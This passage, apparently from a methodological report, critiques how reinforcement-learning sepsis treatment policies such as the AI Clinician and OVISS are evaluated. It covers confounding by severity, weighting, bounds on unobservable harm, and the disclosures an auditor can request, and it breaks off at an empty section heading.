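Suppose a developer proposes a policy of never treating. The mild patients' care matched this policy, and 10 percent of them died. The severe patients' care did not match it, and 40 percent of them died. The graph shows the lowest mortality at a dose of zero, and the odds of death are about one-sixth as high for patients whose care matched the policy. Yet adopting the policy would raise the overall death rate from 25 to 40 percent.

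A policy that copies the doctors exactly looks worse on the same graph. Every patient's care matches it, so the graph has a single point, at 25 percent. Following that policy would save 150 lives compared with never treating.

The figure that would expose the error is the 70 percent, and the records can't supply it because doctors left no severe patient untreated.

### One policy, two databases

The AI Clinician's graphs differ between its two databases. In MIMIC-III, mortality rose on both sides of the recommended fluid dose. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that it nearly doubled among patients who received 1.2 litres less than recommended. In eRI, the same shortfall seemed to have no effect on mortality. The vasopressor curves also differed substantially. Jeter and colleagues asked whether the policy really performed similarly in both databases. The flat fluid curve is also hard to reconcile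 with the 2018 article, which stated that giving more or less of either treatment than recommended was associated with higher mortality in eRI.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues said that better performance was to be expected in MIMIC-III, where they had developed the policy, and that the MIMIC-III graph was noisier because it had far fewer patients, with few at the extremes. Small numbers could well explain an erratic curve. If so, the eRI curve is more reliable, and it shows no higher mortality among patients given less fluid than the policy recommended.

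They also argued that the curves reflect real uncertainty about fluids, citing CLASSIC, a 2016 randomised feasibility trial in septic shock whose outcomes pointed towards a benefit from restricting fluid. The largest trial of fluid restriction in early septic shock later showed no mortality benefit. Uncertainty about fluids is a reasonable defence of the flat curve, but it weakens the case for the recommended dose. If patients who received a litre less did just as well, the graph is no reason to prefer the recommended dose to a smaller one.

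Their last point was about averaging. A patient who gets a litre too much at one step and a litre too little at another has an average gap of zero, and so appears on the graph as having matched the policy. Komorowski and colleagues drew new graphs using the total absolute difference, which would be two litres for this patient, and said that these gave "a different picture". Absolute differences cannot cancel out, but their total grows with every step, so patients with long stays move to the right on the graph even if their doctors were no further from the policy at each step.

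The curves alone show only patterns in the records, such as higher mortality among patients who got much more fluid than the policy recommended. Jeter and colleagues wrote that nobody can evaluate the policy from these curves, because the curves don't account for existing illnesses or for whether antibiotics came in time. For the same reason, the difference between the databases doesn't prove that the policy failed in eRI, although Jeter and colleagues headed that part of their critique "AI Fails in the Philips Healthcare Dataset".

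### Newer versions of the graph

Some developers now include a bad policy for comparison. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy that sets calories, protein and water for tube-fed patients in intensive care. After statistical adjustment, patients whose feeding differed more from this policy died more often, while distance from a random policy showed no such association. This comparison improves on the 2018 graphs, but distance from the learned policy can still reflect severity that the adjustment missed, because the learned policy's recommendations depend on the patient's condition and random ones do not. A policy that gives everyone the same low dose would be a harder test, because distance from it rises with the dose given.

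*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares two learned policies. Patients whose doses of the sedative propofol were close to policy B's died less often, while those whose doses were close to policy A's died more often. Policy B tends to prescribe lower doses, which may explain the result. Patients who received little propofol may have been less ill, in which case policy B benefits in the same way as "never treat" in the worked example. The researchers also examined how agreement with each policy related to the Elixhauser index, but that index covers long-term illnesses rather than how acutely ill a patient is.

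*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* reports an adjusted slope relating how far treatment differed from a policy's recommendations to the risk of death in hospital. The slope was 0.48 for the paper's own policy and about 0.50 for two others trained on different rewards, and the paper concludes that the three were comparably aligned with survival. The slopes would also be similar if they mainly reflected differences between patients. Plotting a random policy on the same axes would help a reader tell which explanation is right.

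*medDreamer* (2025) divides its sepsis graph by SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. Mortality is lowest at a dose difference of zero in every group except patients with high scores, an exception that a single graph of all patients would have hidden. For these patients, the policy never recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. The developers suggest that current treatment of very sick patients may be suboptimal, but the policy may instead have learned to undertreat them, as Gottesman and colleagues' policies did.

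### OVISS and matched care

Instead of measuring a dose gap, developers can compare patients whose doctors did what the policy recommended with patients whose doctors did something else. The most careful recent example is OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues' 2025 study of when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock.

The rule was trained on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, with another 628 held back for internal validation. The external test data came from 3,056 patients in MIMIC-IV, 910 in a multi-hospital database called eICU-CRD and 6,251 at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). Mortality in these three groups ranged from 28 to 43 percent. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommended whether to start vasopressin.

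The rule differed greatly from practice. It would have started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 for doctors, and at a SOFA score of 7 instead of 9. For more than half of the external patients, the rule recommended vasopressin but doctors never gave it. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 14 percent started it in the recommended hour.

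Using importance weighting, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule's average reward exceeded the doctors' by 31 points in the external data (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 52) and by 15 points in the small internal set (interval −48 to 129). The reward combines death with blood pressure, lactate and other measures, so these points don't convert into a death rate. The odds ratio of 0.81 for matched care came from a separate analysis, which compared the odds of death at each time point.

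### How OVISS adjusted for severity

The mortality analysis used inverse probability of treatment weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. Suppose one in five patients at a given severity received vasopressin. Each treated patient counts five times and each untreated patient counts 1.25 times, so the two groups have equal total weight at that severity. Kalimouttou and colleagues accounted for hourly changes in the patients' condition and treatment, and fitted a regression to all the hours together.

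Some adjustment was essential because doctors give vasopressin to sicker patients. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, an analysis from July 2026, found a crude death rate of 53.8 percent in patients who received vasopressin as well as norepinephrine and 38.1 percent in those on norepinephrine alone. The OVISS rule recommends vasopressin for 87 percent of patients, so this confounding would tend to make the rule look worse. The simple mechanism behind the U-curve therefore can't explain the favourable result in OVISS.

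That July 2026 analysis also describes a bias in the opposite direction. A patient has to survive long enough to receive a second drug, so very early deaths fall in the norepinephrine-only group and make that treatment look worse. OVISS classified each hour separately, which should limit this problem.

Weighting cannot help where doctors almost never made one of the choices. In the worked example, no severe patient went untreated, so there is nobody to give extra weight to. If one in a thousand had gone untreated, that patient would count a thousand times. Analysts often cap, or truncate, very large weights. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* warns that truncation can make results steadier but more biased. In *OVISS*, a review for the critical-care website The Bottom Line, Hrishee Vaidya notes that Kalimouttou and colleagues truncated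 their weights and asks what proportion they changed.

### What remains open in OVISS

Weighting balances only what researchers measured. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of infection or on how soon doctors drained or removed it, and *ABC’S of AI* adds antibiotics and culture results to these unmeasured factors. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may reflect "increased clinical vigilance and aggressive monitoring". They offer this as one way the rule might improve outcomes, but vigilance is a confounder. A vigilant team may start both vasopressin and antibiotics early, and the patient may survive because of the antibiotics.

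The study reports an E-value of 1.46. This is the risk ratio that would have to link an unmeasured factor to both matched care and survival for the factor to explain the whole association. A reader can reproduce it. When the outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, and r is its inverse:

r = 1/√0.81 = 1.11

E = r + √(r × (r − 1)) = 1.46

Doing the same with 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, gives 1.27. An unmeasured factor of that strength could make the result statistically non-significant, and good early care could plausibly have that strong an influence.

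Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two falsification tests, which check for associations that shouldn't exist. In one, they tested whether matched care was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). But severe illness raises the risk of death in odd and even hours alike, so this test would probably miss confounding by severity.

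The other test replaced the rule with vasopressin for everyone two hours after the onset of shock, and it also showed no clear association with mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This test is more informative because it shows that the method does not make every rule with early vasopressin look beneficial. If earlier vasopressin were enough to improve outcomes, the two-hour rule should have shown some benefit too. This complicates a popular reading of the study, which Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, gave in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. She said that OVISS doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions, but does show that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier".

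Several reasonable changes to the analysis weakened the result:

| Change | Association between matched care and death |
|---|---|
| Hospital and intensive-care-unit characteristics added, UPMC patients | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not statistically significant |

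Changing the discount factor or reward can produce a different rule. A null result for that rule shows that the original finding depends on choices without an obvious right answer, but it doesn't refute the finding. The Bottom Line gives an example from the reward, which subtracts 20 points for death and adds one for each hour survived. Counting only those two terms, a patient who moves to a ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44 hours.

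The kidney result also needs an explanation. Matched care was associated with less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). This interval is much narrower than the one for death, even though the number of patients who received the therapy was less than half the number who died. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk*, a September 2026 study of patients with cirrhosis, found no kidney benefit from early vasopressin, but it is weak evidence against OVISS because many of those patients may not have had sepsis.

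The two largest randomised trials of vasopressin, VASST and VANISH, found no survival benefit. *ABC'S of AI* considers the OVISS effect larger than expected, because the trials together give a risk ratio of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The difference is smaller than 0.81 and 0.95 suggest, because the OVISS figure of 0.81 is an odds ratio. By the approximation used for the E-value, it corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is inside the trials' interval. The trials didn't test this rule's timing, so they neither confirm nor exclude a benefit from it.

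Readers have drawn different conclusions from the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues. In a commentary for the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, Müller and David called it "outstanding and well-designed" and saw support for earlier, individualised vasopressin. Lesnick, writing for clinicians, found it interesting but not a reason to change practice. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge in the article that confounding may have obscured the true effects. The senior author, Romain Pirracchio, was less cautious in HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*, saying the results show that an individualised rule "can improve the outcome" of patients. The more cautious reading fits the evidence better. OVISS makes a good case for a randomised trial of the rule, but the 300-patient trial listed in Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in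 septic shock* tests a norepinephrine threshold, not this rule.

### Checks on a graph or a matched-care comparison

The quickest check, which requires no new data, is to add curves for a random policy and a no-treatment policy to the graph, using the same patients and dose levels. If either curve resembles the learned policy's, the shape is no evidence for the policy. If both differ from it, the graph has passed a minimum test, but severity may still explain the remaining pattern. The equivalent check for a matched-care comparison is to run the same regression on simple rules, including some that a sensible doctor might use. OVISS compared its rule with three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and all three had higher mortality than doctors' decisions. *ABC’S of AI* objects that these rules start the drug too late to be relevant and proposes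 a threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min instead.

The next check is to stratify patients by severity, preferably measured before treatment began. If doctors in the worked example had left 50 of the 500 severe patients untreated and 35 of them had died, "never treat" would still look good overall, with about 15 percent mortality in matched patients and 40 percent in the others. Among severe patients alone, however, matched patients would do worse, with 70 percent mortality compared with 40 percent in the others. Broad severity groups can still mix very different patients, so a U shape that remains after stratification may be partly due to severity.

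The graph should also show the number of patients, and preferably the number of deaths, in each band along the axis. When doctors in eRI gave too little vasopressor, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min, and only a quarter of the shortfalls exceeded 0.27. The axis extends to a shortfall of 1, so most of the left side is based on a minority of the underdosed patients. A smooth line with a shaded error band can make that region look as well supported as the centre.

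For a weighted comparison such as OVISS, readers need the same details of weights and caps as for a policy value, plus the illness severity of matched and unmatched patients before and after weighting. The unadjusted odds ratio should appear beside the adjusted one so readers can see how much of the result comes from the adjustment.

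## What cannot be determined without patient-level detail

Developers could answer many of the questions raised so far by publishing a few more totals. Answering others requires each patient's trajectory and the policy's recommendation at each step. Some questions can't be answered even with that data, because doctors rarely gave the treatment in question or nobody took the measurement that matters. An auditor who can tell these cases apart knows when to ask the developers for more data and when to ask for a trial.

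### Harm inside a good average

Suppose a developer reports that a policy would lower mortality from 21 to 18 percent in 10,000 patients. With an undiscounted reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the policy value rises from 58 to 64. The following breakdown fits those figures exactly.

| | Patients | Deaths under clinicians | Deaths under the policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subgroup | 500 | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) | +200 |
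| Everyone else | 9,500 | 1,900 (20%) | 1,400 (14.7%) | −500 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,100 (21%) | 1,800 (18%) | −300 |

Suppose a policy saves 300 lives overall but doubles the death rate for 500 patients, or one in twenty. The headline figures would be the same if it helped everyone a little. A dose histogram would hardly help identify the harm, because changing every dose in such a small subgroup would shift the bars by only about five percentage points. If the subgroup could be found and doctors treated those 500 patients instead, the number of lives saved would rise from 300 to 500.

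Fluid treatment in intensive care may have real examples of this. The CLOVERS trial randomised 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis to restricted or liberal fluids for 24 hours. The review *Fluids in sepsis* gives nearly equal death rates by day 90, 14.0 percent with restricted fluids and 14.9 percent with liberal fluids. In *Molecular Phenotyping of Patients with Sepsis and Kidney Injury*, Kiernan, Zelnick and colleagues (2024) divided 846 of these patients, all with kidney dysfunction, into two groups using three proteins in blood samples taken before randomisation. In the smaller group, of 241 patients, 41 percent died within 28 days on liberal fluids and 26 percent on restricted fluids. In the other 605, the rates were 11 percent on liberal fluids and 10 percent on restricted fluids.

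The evidence for a real difference between the groups is moderate. The p-value was 0.03, but excluding patients already on long-term dialysis raised it to 0.16, and Kiernan and colleagues call the findings hypothesis-generating. If the difference is real, it would be hard to find in ordinary records because hospitals don't routinely measure the three proteins. An auditor who stratified by SOFA score would also have missed it, since the effect of the fluid strategy did not vary with that score. Even with full disclosure of a database such as MIMIC-III, finding this subgroup would require new measurements.

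In a trial in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, mortality at 60 days was 25 percent with conservative fluids and 28 percent with liberal fluids. *Challenges in ARDS Definition, Management, and Identification of Effective Personalized Therapies* reports this difference as non-significant (p = 0.30). Pensier and Lorne (2026), in *Inflammatory Subphenotypes for Fluid Management in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, describe a later analysis in which two inflammatory subgroups responded to the fluid strategies in opposite directions, but they advise against dosing fluids by subgroup. Some patients have unrecognised right heart failure and may tolerate extra fluid badly, and the inflammatory label doesn't identify them. Subgroup results can therefore still average over patients who respond differently to treatment.

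Taken to the level of single patients, the question has no complete answer. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) uses the term *fraction negatively affected* for the probability that an intervention worsens an individual's outcome. As *What's the Harm?* (2022) explains, no data can identify this fraction, not even data from an experiment. Each patient gets one treatment, and nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on the other. Data can only set limits on it. If the death rate is m₀ under the clinicians and m₁ under the policy, the fraction of patients whom the policy kills and the clinicians would have saved lies between these two values:

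lowest: m₁ − m₀, or zero if that is negative

highest: the smaller of m₁ and 1 − m₀

The overall rates of 21 and 18 percent are consistent with the policy harming anywhere from 0 to 1,800 of the 10,000 patients. Disclosing one well-chosen split, as in the table, raises the minimum to 200 but lowers the maximum only to 1,700 (200 to 300 patients in the subgroup and 0 to 1,400 among the rest). *What's the Harm?* derives the tightest limits that all the recorded baseline characteristics allow, and a range usually remains.

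The table also includes deaths under the policy, which no developer can observe. If the policy has never treated anyone, those deaths have to be estimated by off-policy evaluation, which soon has too few usable patients in a small subgroup. If about 500 of eRI's 80,000 patients had non-zero weight, a subgroup of 5 percent would contribute around 25 of them. Patient-level detail is more dependable for showing what the policy recommends for these patients and how that differs from what their doctors did. If the policy withholds vasopressors from 500 patients in shock, a clinician will object even without an estimate of deaths.

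### Patients merged into one record

Developers who can't release trajectories may offer a table that groups similar patients, such as one row for each of the AI Clinician's 750 states. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) shows when such grouped data are enough to determine a policy's value.

The assumptions are generous to the reader, who sees every treatment and outcome and knows exactly how likely the clinicians and the audited policy were to choose each treatment for each kind of patient. They also assume that nothing unrecorded influences both treatment and outcome. The only limitation is that the release merges some patients who differed, so the reader can't tell which of them received which treatment.

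The condition concerns the evaluation weight, which for a single policy is the importance weight for one decision:

w(h, a) = π(a | h) / μ(a | h)

Here h is the patient's full history, a is a treatment, π is the audited policy and μ is the clinicians' policy. The release determines the policy's value if and only if, for each treatment, all the histories merged into one record have the same weight. If the weights differ, at least two possible states of the world would produce the same released data but give the policy different values. Data from more patients would not resolve this, because it would only make estimates for the merged records more precise.

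A small example shows how much information can be lost. One record merges equal numbers of A patients and B patients. Clinicians treat a randomly chosen half of each type. Survival is 80 percent among both treated and untreated patients, so the drug appears to do nothing. The audited policy is to treat only B patients. Both of the following possibilities fit the data.

| Survival | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
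|---|---|---|
| A, treated | 100% | 60% |
| A, untreated | 60% | 100% |
| B, treated | 60% | 100% |
| B, untreated | 100% | 60% |
| All treated patients | 80% | 80% |
| All untreated patients | 80% | 80% |
| **Value of "treat only B"** | **60%** | **100%** |

The value can also lie anywhere between 60 and 100 percent, so the policy might be the best possible rule for these patients or the worst. Ten million more records of the same kind would not narrow that range. Disclosing one more letter for each record, A or B, would determine the value.

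The result follows from the weights. For the drug, "treat only B" has a weight of 0 for A patients (0 divided by 0.5) and 2 for B patients (1 divided by 0.5). "Treat everyone" has a weight of 2 for both types, so its value is exactly 80 percent on the same data. A release can therefore be sufficient to evaluate one policy but useless for evaluating another. It can also be sufficient to compare two policies without determining the value of either. If both policies treat the patients in this record the same way and differ only for other patients, the ambiguity from this record cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

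Lee and colleagues also give a limit on the damage. For outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the widest range that any data could leave for one record is

Ω = min over c of [ max over h of Σₐ μ(a | h) × |w(h, a) − cₐ| ]

To calculate Ω, developers choose one compromise weight cₐ for each treatment, use it for the whole record, and make the misfit as small as possible for the patient whom the compromises fit worst. In the example, the best compromise is 1 for both treatments. Every patient's true weights are 0 and 2, each 1 away from the compromise, so Ω is 1, or 100 percentage points. The actual range was 40 points, but it would have reached 100 if survival had been 50 percent in both groups. Ω is a worst case, but it is useful because developers can calculate it from the two policies before anyone looks at an outcome.

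Although the AI Clinician gives everyone in a state the same recommendation, a table of its states is not enough if doctors treated patients within a state differently, because each patient's weight also depends on how likely the doctors were to choose the treatment given. Suppose a state merges 1,000 mildly ill and 1,000 severely ill patients. Doctors treat 100 of the mild and 900 of the severe, and 600 of those 1,000 treated patients survive. The obvious estimate of survival if everyone were treated is 60 percent. But if all 100 treated mild patients survived, then 500 of the 900 severe ones did, and treating everyone would give a survival rate of 78 percent. If all 100 died, the rate would be 33 percent. The table of states alone cannot rule out either case. Medical knowledge makes the second absurd, and assuming that mild patients do at least as well as severe ones raises the lower end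 of the range to 60 percent.

Disclosing the full patient trajectories would separate the patients merged in the summary table only if the trajectories record what the doctors were responding to. They contain laboratory values that the clustering program made less precise, but not the patient's colour or the tone of a nurse's warning. Patients who differed only in such unrecorded signs would remain merged. Coarse time steps can merge patients in much the same way.

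### A repair that needs only labels

Lee and colleagues propose adding a label to each merged record, with a fixed maximum number of categories. Their method measures the distance between two patient histories by how much the policies' choices differ between them. It starts from one history and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those chosen so far, until it reaches the maximum. Every other patient then joins the nearest chosen history. The method repeats this from each possible starting point and keeps the grouping with the smallest worst-case ambiguity. That ambiguity is at most twice the lowest achievable on the same histories, provided that clinicians treated everyone in the original record with the same probabilities.

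The test data came from KuaiRec, a non-medical collection of users' responses to short videos. The users' responses to nearly all the videos are known, so the researchers could compare their ranges with the true values. The starting release kept only two coarse facts about how active each user was. With up to 64 labels per record, the repair narrowed the ranges for comparisons between policies by a median of 93 percent. Labels based on the users' features, or assigned at random, narrowed them by only 26 to 30 percent, so the benefit depended heavily on which details were added.

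A simpler rule, which grouped users by what the audited policies would choose for them, did about as well as the repair. It worked because the test assigned videos uniformly at random, so the weights varied only with the policies' choices. Doctors don't treat at random, so a hospital release would also need to separate patients by how likely doctors were to treat them. Even after the repair, the data showed which of two policies was better in only 57 percent of comparisons.

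The theory covers a single decision, whereas a sepsis policy makes about 14 in a row. Each later decision depends on a patient's condition, which earlier doses helped to produce, and the weights multiply across decisions, so a release for a sequential policy would have to preserve more detail. An auditor could still reasonably apply the principle by asking a developer who must keep trajectories private to split each row of a grouped table by what the policy recommends and by how likely doctors were to give each treatment. Neither label contains a date or a time of admission, though very small groups could still threaten privacy.

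### Treatments that doctors hardly ever gave

Even with every patient's trajectory, an auditor can't learn from the records what happens after a treatment that doctors almost never chose. ICU-Sepsis, a simulator modelled on the AI Clinician, illustrates the problem because its designers had to fill in the missing outcomes for such treatments.

The current version of the simulator has 713 patient states and 25 actions, or 17,825 state-action pairs. The designers estimated an action's effect in a state only if the records contained more than 20 occurrences of it there, which left 2,238 supported pairs. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) explains that for the other 87 percent, the simulator behaves as if the patient had received a randomly chosen action supported in that state. This was a reasonable way to let standard learning programs run without giving them access to unsupported actions, but the simulator's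 results for those pairs don't show how the treatments affect patients.

Because of that choice, random treatment has a value of 0.78 in the simulator, compared with 0.01 if unsupported actions always led to death. Alif and colleagues proved that these two ways of filling the gaps can serve as the ends of a range.

The lower bound comes from assuming that every unsupported action kills. No outcome is worse than death, so the true value can't be below this figure, whatever those treatments really do. The upper bound comes from the simulator's averaging rule. It holds if there is *no hidden benefit*, meaning that taking an unsupported action once and then continuing with the policy is no better than taking an average supported action instead. The records can't confirm this assumption. Without it, the upper bound has to allow for the possibility that every unsupported action saves the patient:

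upper bound without assumptions = lower bound + p

Here p is the probability that the policy takes at least one unsupported action during a stay. For random treatment this gives 0.008 + 0.989 = 0.997.

| Policy | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy limited to supported actions | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| A learned policy without that limit | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 | 0.133 |
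| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 | 0.476 |
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 | 0.989 |

The clinicians' row has a wide range even though the number of their patients who survived is known. This is because the simulator discards the results of each rare treatment, and clinicians gave at least one such treatment in nearly half of stays. An auditor with the original records can count the clinicians' surviving patients, but no such count exists for the other policies.

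One policy certainly beats another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Alif and colleagues applied this test to 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. Among comparisons in which at least one policy took unsupported actions, the test settled 6.6 percent without any assumption and 46.3 percent assuming the losing policy had no hidden benefit. But allowing a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit reduced the share to 24.9 percent. For the learned policy in the table, that tenth is less than half a percentage point of survival.

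In a separate set of 19 policies, the test without assumptions could not show that any policy was better than random treatment. Medical knowledge makes it implausible that random dosing saves 99.7 percent of septic patients, but the records alone don't rule it out. An auditor can use such knowledge if the audit states it as an assumption that a clinician could dispute.

Alif and colleagues tested the assumption of no hidden benefit on a sepsis simulator whose workings they knew exactly. With exact figures for the supported treatments, all 41,907 conclusions that relied on the assumption were right. But on artificial problems designed so that rare actions were better than common ones, about two-thirds of such conclusions were wrong. Doctors may avoid a treatment because it is dangerous or merely because it isn't customary, and the assumption suits only the first case. It is also hard to reconcile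 with the hope of discovering better care. Komorowski and colleagues, defending the AI Clinician's wider use of vasopressors, argued that algorithms may point to treatment patterns that are new or infrequent. A new pattern can be an improvement only if the rarely used treatment has some benefit that ordinary practice has missed.

The ranges also depend on correct figures for the supported treatments. When Alif and colleagues estimated these figures from simulated records, as any real developer would have to do from real ones, about one in ten settled comparisons was wrong. When they also left diabetes status, which the simulated doctors could see, out of the state description, 44 percent were wrong. More records or a finer state description would reduce these errors. Estimating the effects of untried treatments requires a trial or records from hospitals where doctors use them.

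### What the figure of 513 states covers

Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of 750 states, patients had received the policy's recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. They offered this as evidence that the policy recommends treatments doctors often give.

Five percent of a state's observations may be very few. Gottesman and colleagues' similar MIMIC-III cohort had about 250,000 observed steps, which would average roughly 330 for each of 750 states. Five percent of that is about 17, which would fail the ICU-Sepsis requirement of more than 20, and those 17 steps could come from fewer than 17 patients. Even with 17 separate patients and a true death rate of 20 percent, the standard error of the estimated death rate would be about 10 percentage points. Many of the 513 states may be far above the 5 percent line, but the count doesn't show how far above it each state is.

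The count also covers states, not patients or decisions. Komorowski and colleagues say it applies "over 2/3 of the time", which would be right only if patients spent equal time in every state. If the remaining 237 states are rare, the policy's recommendations are better supported than the count suggests. If those states contain the sickest patients, a large share of the deaths may occur where the policy recommends a treatment that at most one patient in twenty received. Weighting the states by number of patients, and separately by number of deaths, would show whether either is true.

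Merging different patients into one state can make support look better than it is. Suppose a state contains 280 mildly ill and 50 severely ill patients, and the policy recommends no vasopressor. Doctors withheld it from 20 of the mildly ill patients and none of the severely ill ones. They therefore took the recommended action 6 percent of the time, which passes the test, but the records contain no severely ill patients in this state who went without a vasopressor. Disclosure would let an auditor see this gap but would not supply the missing data.

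Support also shrinks quickly over a course of treatment. If 5 percent of patients received the treatment the policy recommends at each of three steps, and the steps were independent, only one patient in 8,000 would have followed the policy throughout.

A fuller version of the figure would therefore list, for every state, the number of patients, the number who received the recommended action, and the deaths in each group. The developers could produce this from data they already have. Where almost no patients or none received the recommended action, the auditor could see that the recommendation rests on the learning program's extrapolation, and no further disclosure would supply the evidence for it.

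### Two sepsis rates from one flow diagram

Jeter and colleagues calculated from the AI Clinician's flow diagram for eRI that 83.5 percent of patients had sepsis, a figure they called absurd. The diagram starts with more than 3.3 million patients and ends with 80,257. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they could not understand where the 83.5 percent came from, and gave a figure of 10.4 percent.

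Both figures have the same numerator, 107,450 patients with sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues divided it by 1,030,013, after adding back 901,383 patients who had received no antibiotics or had no sample sent for microbiology, and who therefore had no sign of infection. Without those patients, the denominator is 128,630 and the share with sepsis is 83.5 percent. Jeter and colleagues had in effect calculated that share among patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection.

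Of the two rates, 10.4 percent is the more sensible for intensive care, but it isn't the sepsis rate in eRI either. Its larger denominator still leaves out about 2.3 million patients, including 1.66 million whom the developers excluded for missing data. The rate across the database could be anywhere from about 3 percent, if none of the 2.3 million had sepsis, to about 72 percent, if all of them did. The diagram can't narrow this range, and both sides acknowledge the difficulty. Jeter and colleagues wrote that the true incidence was impossible to calculate from the published numbers, and Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the exclusions made it hard to calculate.

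The incidence matters less than whether the 80,257 patients resemble those the policy would be used to treat. Jeter and colleagues took the scale of the exclusions as a sign of poor data. Komorowski and colleagues answered that they had set the criteria for excluding hospitals in advance. They found it hard to see how leaving out a hospital that lacked the staff to test an electronic interface could fatally bias a study of how patients respond to fluids. That is a fair defence where the body's response is concerned. But hospitals with fewer technical resources may also admit different patients or start treatment later, so results from the included hospitals may not apply to them.

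The developers could check much of this without new data. According to their reply, laboratory results, bedside vital signs and admission records reached the database from nearly all its hospitals. A table comparing age, severity and death rates between included and excluded hospitals would show whether the exclusions had changed the mix of patients. Outsiders can't compile this table, since Imperial College London lists the database as "not publicly available in full".

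The developers disclosed another exclusion only in the reply. Because the eRI database was so large, they included only patients whose sepsis began within 36 hours of admission to intensive care, and used data from only the first 72 hours after admission. In MIMIC-III, they had set the period for each patient individually. The external test therefore includes no patients who developed sepsis on their third day in intensive care, so a policy meant for such patients would need a separate test.

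Jeter and colleagues also questioned how often the remaining hospitals recorded treatment. The developers had expected at least six records of fluids or vasopressors a day, one for each four-hour step, but all six could fall within one step and leave the other 20 hours without records. The time stamps would show whether this happened. Some hospitals never recorded the running rate of their infusion pumps. No disclosure can recover the doses given there, so an evaluation at those hospitals would have to begin by recording doses.

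## What an auditor can ask for and who can require it

Much of the evidence missing from aggregate reports already exists on the developers' computers. An auditor should first ask for the part that contains no information about individual patients.

### Six requests, in order

| | Request | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reward for each outcome, the discount factor, the average number of steps and the death rate among test patients | What death rate does the policy value imply, and is it believable? |
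| 2 | For each policy compared: the effective sample size, the heaviest patient's share of the weight, any cap on weights, and the weighted patients' severity on admission | Whose outcomes produced the estimate? |
| 3 | The full table of recommendations, with the number of patients and deaths in each state and the number who received the recommended action | What does the policy recommend, and how often have doctors tried it? |
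| 4 | The code, the database queries that selected the cohort, the identifiers of the included stays and the random starting points | Can someone else get the same policy from the same patients? |
| 5 | For every step of every test patient's stay: the state, the treatment given, the recommendation and the final outcome | Which patients would the policy treat differently, and do its doses jump from one step to the next? |
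| 6 | Supervised access to the underlying records | Do patients in the same state really resemble each other, and does the result survive a different analysis? |

The items are ordered by how easy they are to disclose and how soon a bad answer can end the audit. The first two fit on half a page and identify nobody, so privacy is no reason to refuse them. If three patients account for 90 percent of the weight, the value estimate has failed, and the auditor can report that without negotiating for any records.

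The third request assumes that the policy is a table, as the AI Clinician's is. Policies built on neural networks or language models have no rows, so the closest substitute is the trained model or a service that returns a recommendation when the auditor enters a patient's measurements. The auditor can then test invented patients, but still needs counts of what doctors did, grouped by relevant variables such as blood pressure and current vasopressor dose. For a language model, the request should also cover the exact model version and the instructions that accompany each case, because changing either can change the doses.

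Developers can meet the fifth request without releasing dates, laboratory values or ages if they number the steps and give only the state at each one. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because over 14 steps with 25 possible actions, many patients will have a unique sequence of doses. Someone with access to the hospital's charts could identify those patients.

### Why developers hold material back

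Privacy is the usual reason for refusing, and it is a good reason to refuse the fifth and sixth requests. Data licences are a separate obstacle. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that they could not release the databases they used because the organisations holding the records control access. They explained how to apply for access and published the steps for extracting their dataset. A developer may therefore be willing to grant the fifth or sixth request but have no right to do so, in which case the auditor has to approach the data holder.

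Commercial interest is harder to assess from outside. Jeter and colleagues noted that Philips, which supplied the AI Clinician's test data, had a division "dedicated to monetizing healthcare analytics". The developers never cited this as a reason for restricting access, and nothing in the exchange shows that it was one. Still, anyone who wants to check the external result has to ask a company with an interest in it.

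A company selling a policy has a fair reason to insist on a confidentiality agreement for the table of recommendations, because the table is the product and a competitor could copy it. That reason doesn't apply to an effective sample size, which would be of little use to a competitor.

### Partial remedies

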